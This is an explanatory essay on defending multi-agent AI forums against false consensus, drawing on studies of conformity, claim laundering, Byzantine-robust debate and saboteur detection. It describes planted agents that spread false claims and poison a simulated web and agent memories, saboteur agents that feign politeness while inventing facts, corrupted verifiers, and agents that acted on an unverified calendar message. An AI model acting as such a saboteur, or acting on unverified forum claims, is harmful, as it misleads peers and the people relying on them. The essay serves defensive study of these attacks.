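An agent can protect its own judgement by writing down an answer before it opens the thread. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) estimated how much discussion reduces the diversity of answers. They gave 30 copies of a small model difficult arithmetic problems and let them revise their answers twice. When each copy saw only its own previous answer, the group's answers were as varied as those of about six independent agents. When the copies saw each other's answers, the figure fell to 1.8.

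The researchers also showed agents irrelevant text, taken from answers to other questions. On these problems, that improved accuracy about as much as reconsidering alone, and real debate added little more. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from reconsidering, which an agent can do without reading anyone else's answer. The same experiments support mixing models, since combining three model families was the only change tested that raised the limit on a group's effective size.

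Careful reasoning helps too, but only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models alone and then showed them a group that unanimously disagreed. When asked to work through the problem before committing to an answer, the models were 7.2 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer when the group was wrong, and 9.6 points more likely to accept a correction when the group was right. These gains came in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and factual recall, the models got better at resisting wrong groups only by getting worse at accepting corrections, or the reverse. An agent therefore needs a source for questions it cannot answer by reasoning, such as who wrote a novel.

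### Count sources, not speakers

For the backup program, suppose 12 of the 20 posts link to three articles, all of which repeat the same press release. Another seven posts say only that the program is reliable, and one includes the log of a test in which somebody deleted a folder and restored it. An agent could trace the claim as follows:

1. Follow each link back to the earliest version of the claim.
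2. Group the posts that rely on the same origin, and treat all those with no traceable origin as one group.
3. Ask whether each origin was in a position to know.

This leaves one press release, one group of unsupported assertions and one test. Even if the agent thought the press release and the test were each 70% likely to be right, two such independent sources would multiply the odds by only about 5.4. The test is more useful than this calculation suggests, because the agent can repeat it.

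*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where counting articles failed. Paid services filled the web with promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. An agent that looked for a genuine report from someone who had used the wristband could not have found one, however many articles it read.

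The argument for tracing claims to their origins rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Claim laundering also removes the origins that an agent would look for. Counting all untraceable reports as one source is safer, but it is unfair to honest witnesses who each saw something independently and have no document to cite.

### Check with something the forum cannot write to

A stated reason is easier to test than a bare opinion. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that an honest agent with a correct step can offer an argument its peers can verify. But an agent that receives an argument has to check it, because Hussain and Nielbo found that a one-line rationale made a wrong group slightly more persuasive.

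*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared several defences in groups of six agents that discussed factual questions for five rounds while an attacker interfered. External verification checked individual claims against outside evidence. Trust weighting gave less influence to agents that had made false claims, and isolation shut out those that had made too many.

| Defence | False claims | Accuracy |
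|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Isolation | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Trust weighting | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| External verification | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

Verification was the best single measure, although the differences are modest and some figures vary slightly between the paper's tables. It also gives an attacker a new target. When the attacker corrupted the verifier to favour false claims, accuracy without the adaptive defences fell to 75%, lower than when the attacker controlled one or two agents.

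A web search may be a corrupted verifier of this kind. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, agents could search a simulated web, but the planted agents published articles there, and so did any honest agents they had convinced. Up to 96% of honest agents came to accept the false claims. A check is safer if it relies on something the forum's members cannot alter. The agent could test the backup program by installing it in an isolated environment, deleting a test file and trying to restore it.

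Noticing that nobody has verified a claim is not enough either. In the scheduling experiments by Chugh and colleagues, some agents recognised that a message about a cancelled appointment was unverified but changed the calendar anyway. An owner could prevent this with software that blocks any action based on a forum claim until a check confirms the claim.

### Keep unchecked claims out of memory

An agent's notes can preserve a false claim long after the discussion has ended. Yu and colleagues gave each agent a private memory, which it rewrote after every round to summarise what it had read and concluded. When the researchers then silenced the agents planted to promote false claims, acceptance of those claims barely fell.

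This test shows that banning the operator's accounts may come too late, though it doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the articles, which also stayed online. Corrections aimed at a specific claim worked better than general precautions, and the most effective intervention reduced the share of agents who believed the claim from 84.4% to 27.8%.

A safer memory would store forum text as a dated quotation, with the account's name, the claimed source and a note that nobody has checked it. If the agent writes only "the backup program is reliable", it cannot tell later whether it learned this from a test or from 20 unknown accounts. Keeping unchecked claims separate takes storage and repeated checks, and the agent will sometimes do without useful information because it has not had time to verify it.

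### Can a group of agents contain a liar?

Engineers call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including by telling different lies to different peers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a discussion method for groups that may contain such agents. Each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and those of its peers. It discards the answers of up to *F* peers that it scored below its own and revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the largest number of faulty agents it expects among its peers.

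The researchers compared this with an older method that trusts agents' stated confidence. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that could solve every problem in a mathematics contest joined three adversaries that claimed complete confidence. After six rounds, the honest agents' accuracy had fallen to 10% under the older method and 93% under the new one, so even with the new method they would have done better without discussion. Weaker agents had more to gain, and in another test on mathematics problems their accuracy rose from 26% to 34%.

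The tests used groups of seven or nine, questions with clear answers and one kind of adversary. An overconfident agent may also score correct peers below itself and discard them. A more serious problem for an open forum is that nobody can choose *F* if an operator can add accounts at will. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) has separate evaluators score the workers' answers, but an operator who can register workers may also be able to register evaluators.

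Another approach is to find the hostile agent and remove it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, planted saboteurs that stayed polite and in character while they argued for inferior answers, changed the question, invented facts or wasted time. Their detector estimated each agent's personality from its messages, watched for changes and asked follow-up questions. Its F1 score was 78% to 81% for saboteurs that promoted inferior answers and 65% to 70% for those that wasted time. Each of these discussions contained a saboteur, so a larger share of the detector's accusations would be false on a forum where most groups have none.

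Removing a suspect raised accuracy by about ten percentage points in several settings, but reduced it on programming tasks, probably because the group lost a worker. Reminding the suspect of its task worked better there, raising accuracy by two to four points. Adding honest agents did not reduce the damage. When one saboteur changed the question, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 56% in groups of three to 31% in groups of six.

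### What does suspicion cost?

Extra queries are the smallest burden for many agents. Over six rounds, the method of Lee and colleagues needs 13 model calls per agent instead of one. At the earlier estimate of $180 for 300,000 short comments, 13 similar calls to a small model would cost about 0.8 cents, though prompts that include every peer's answer would cost more. In Jamshidi's experiments, adding verification to a group discussion increased token use by 18% and running time by 24%.

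The larger drawback of suspicion is that an agent also rejects good advice. Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off for six methods of making models less conformist. Every method that helped models resist a wrong group also made them less likely to learn from a right one, except reasoning on questions that the models could work out. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published method made models 7.9 percentage points more likely to keep a correct answer and 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction.

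These figures suggest when stubbornness pays. Suppose an agent disagrees with a unanimous group, one of the two is right, and the agent is right in a fraction *q* of such cases. The method helps only if:

7.9 × *q* > 15.3 × (1 − *q*)

That requires *q* to be above 66%. A competent agent may well be right that often on a forum overrun by fake accounts. It probably would not be among honest and knowledgeable peers, so the same instruction would make it less accurate there.

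Suspicion can also stop honest agents from cooperating. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents had to agree on a number, and none had a stake in which one they chose. Merely mentioning that some participants might be malicious made agreement less likely, even though everyone was honest.

These defences are especially likely to reject true minority reports. The first report that the backup program deletes files contradicts 20 other accounts, has no second source and may come from a newcomer. A rule that discards outliers would exclude it, and so would a rule that waits for independent confirmation. The agent should run a quick test before dismissing such a report, particularly when a mistake would do serious harm. Restoring one deleted file takes a few minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how many accounts are on each side.
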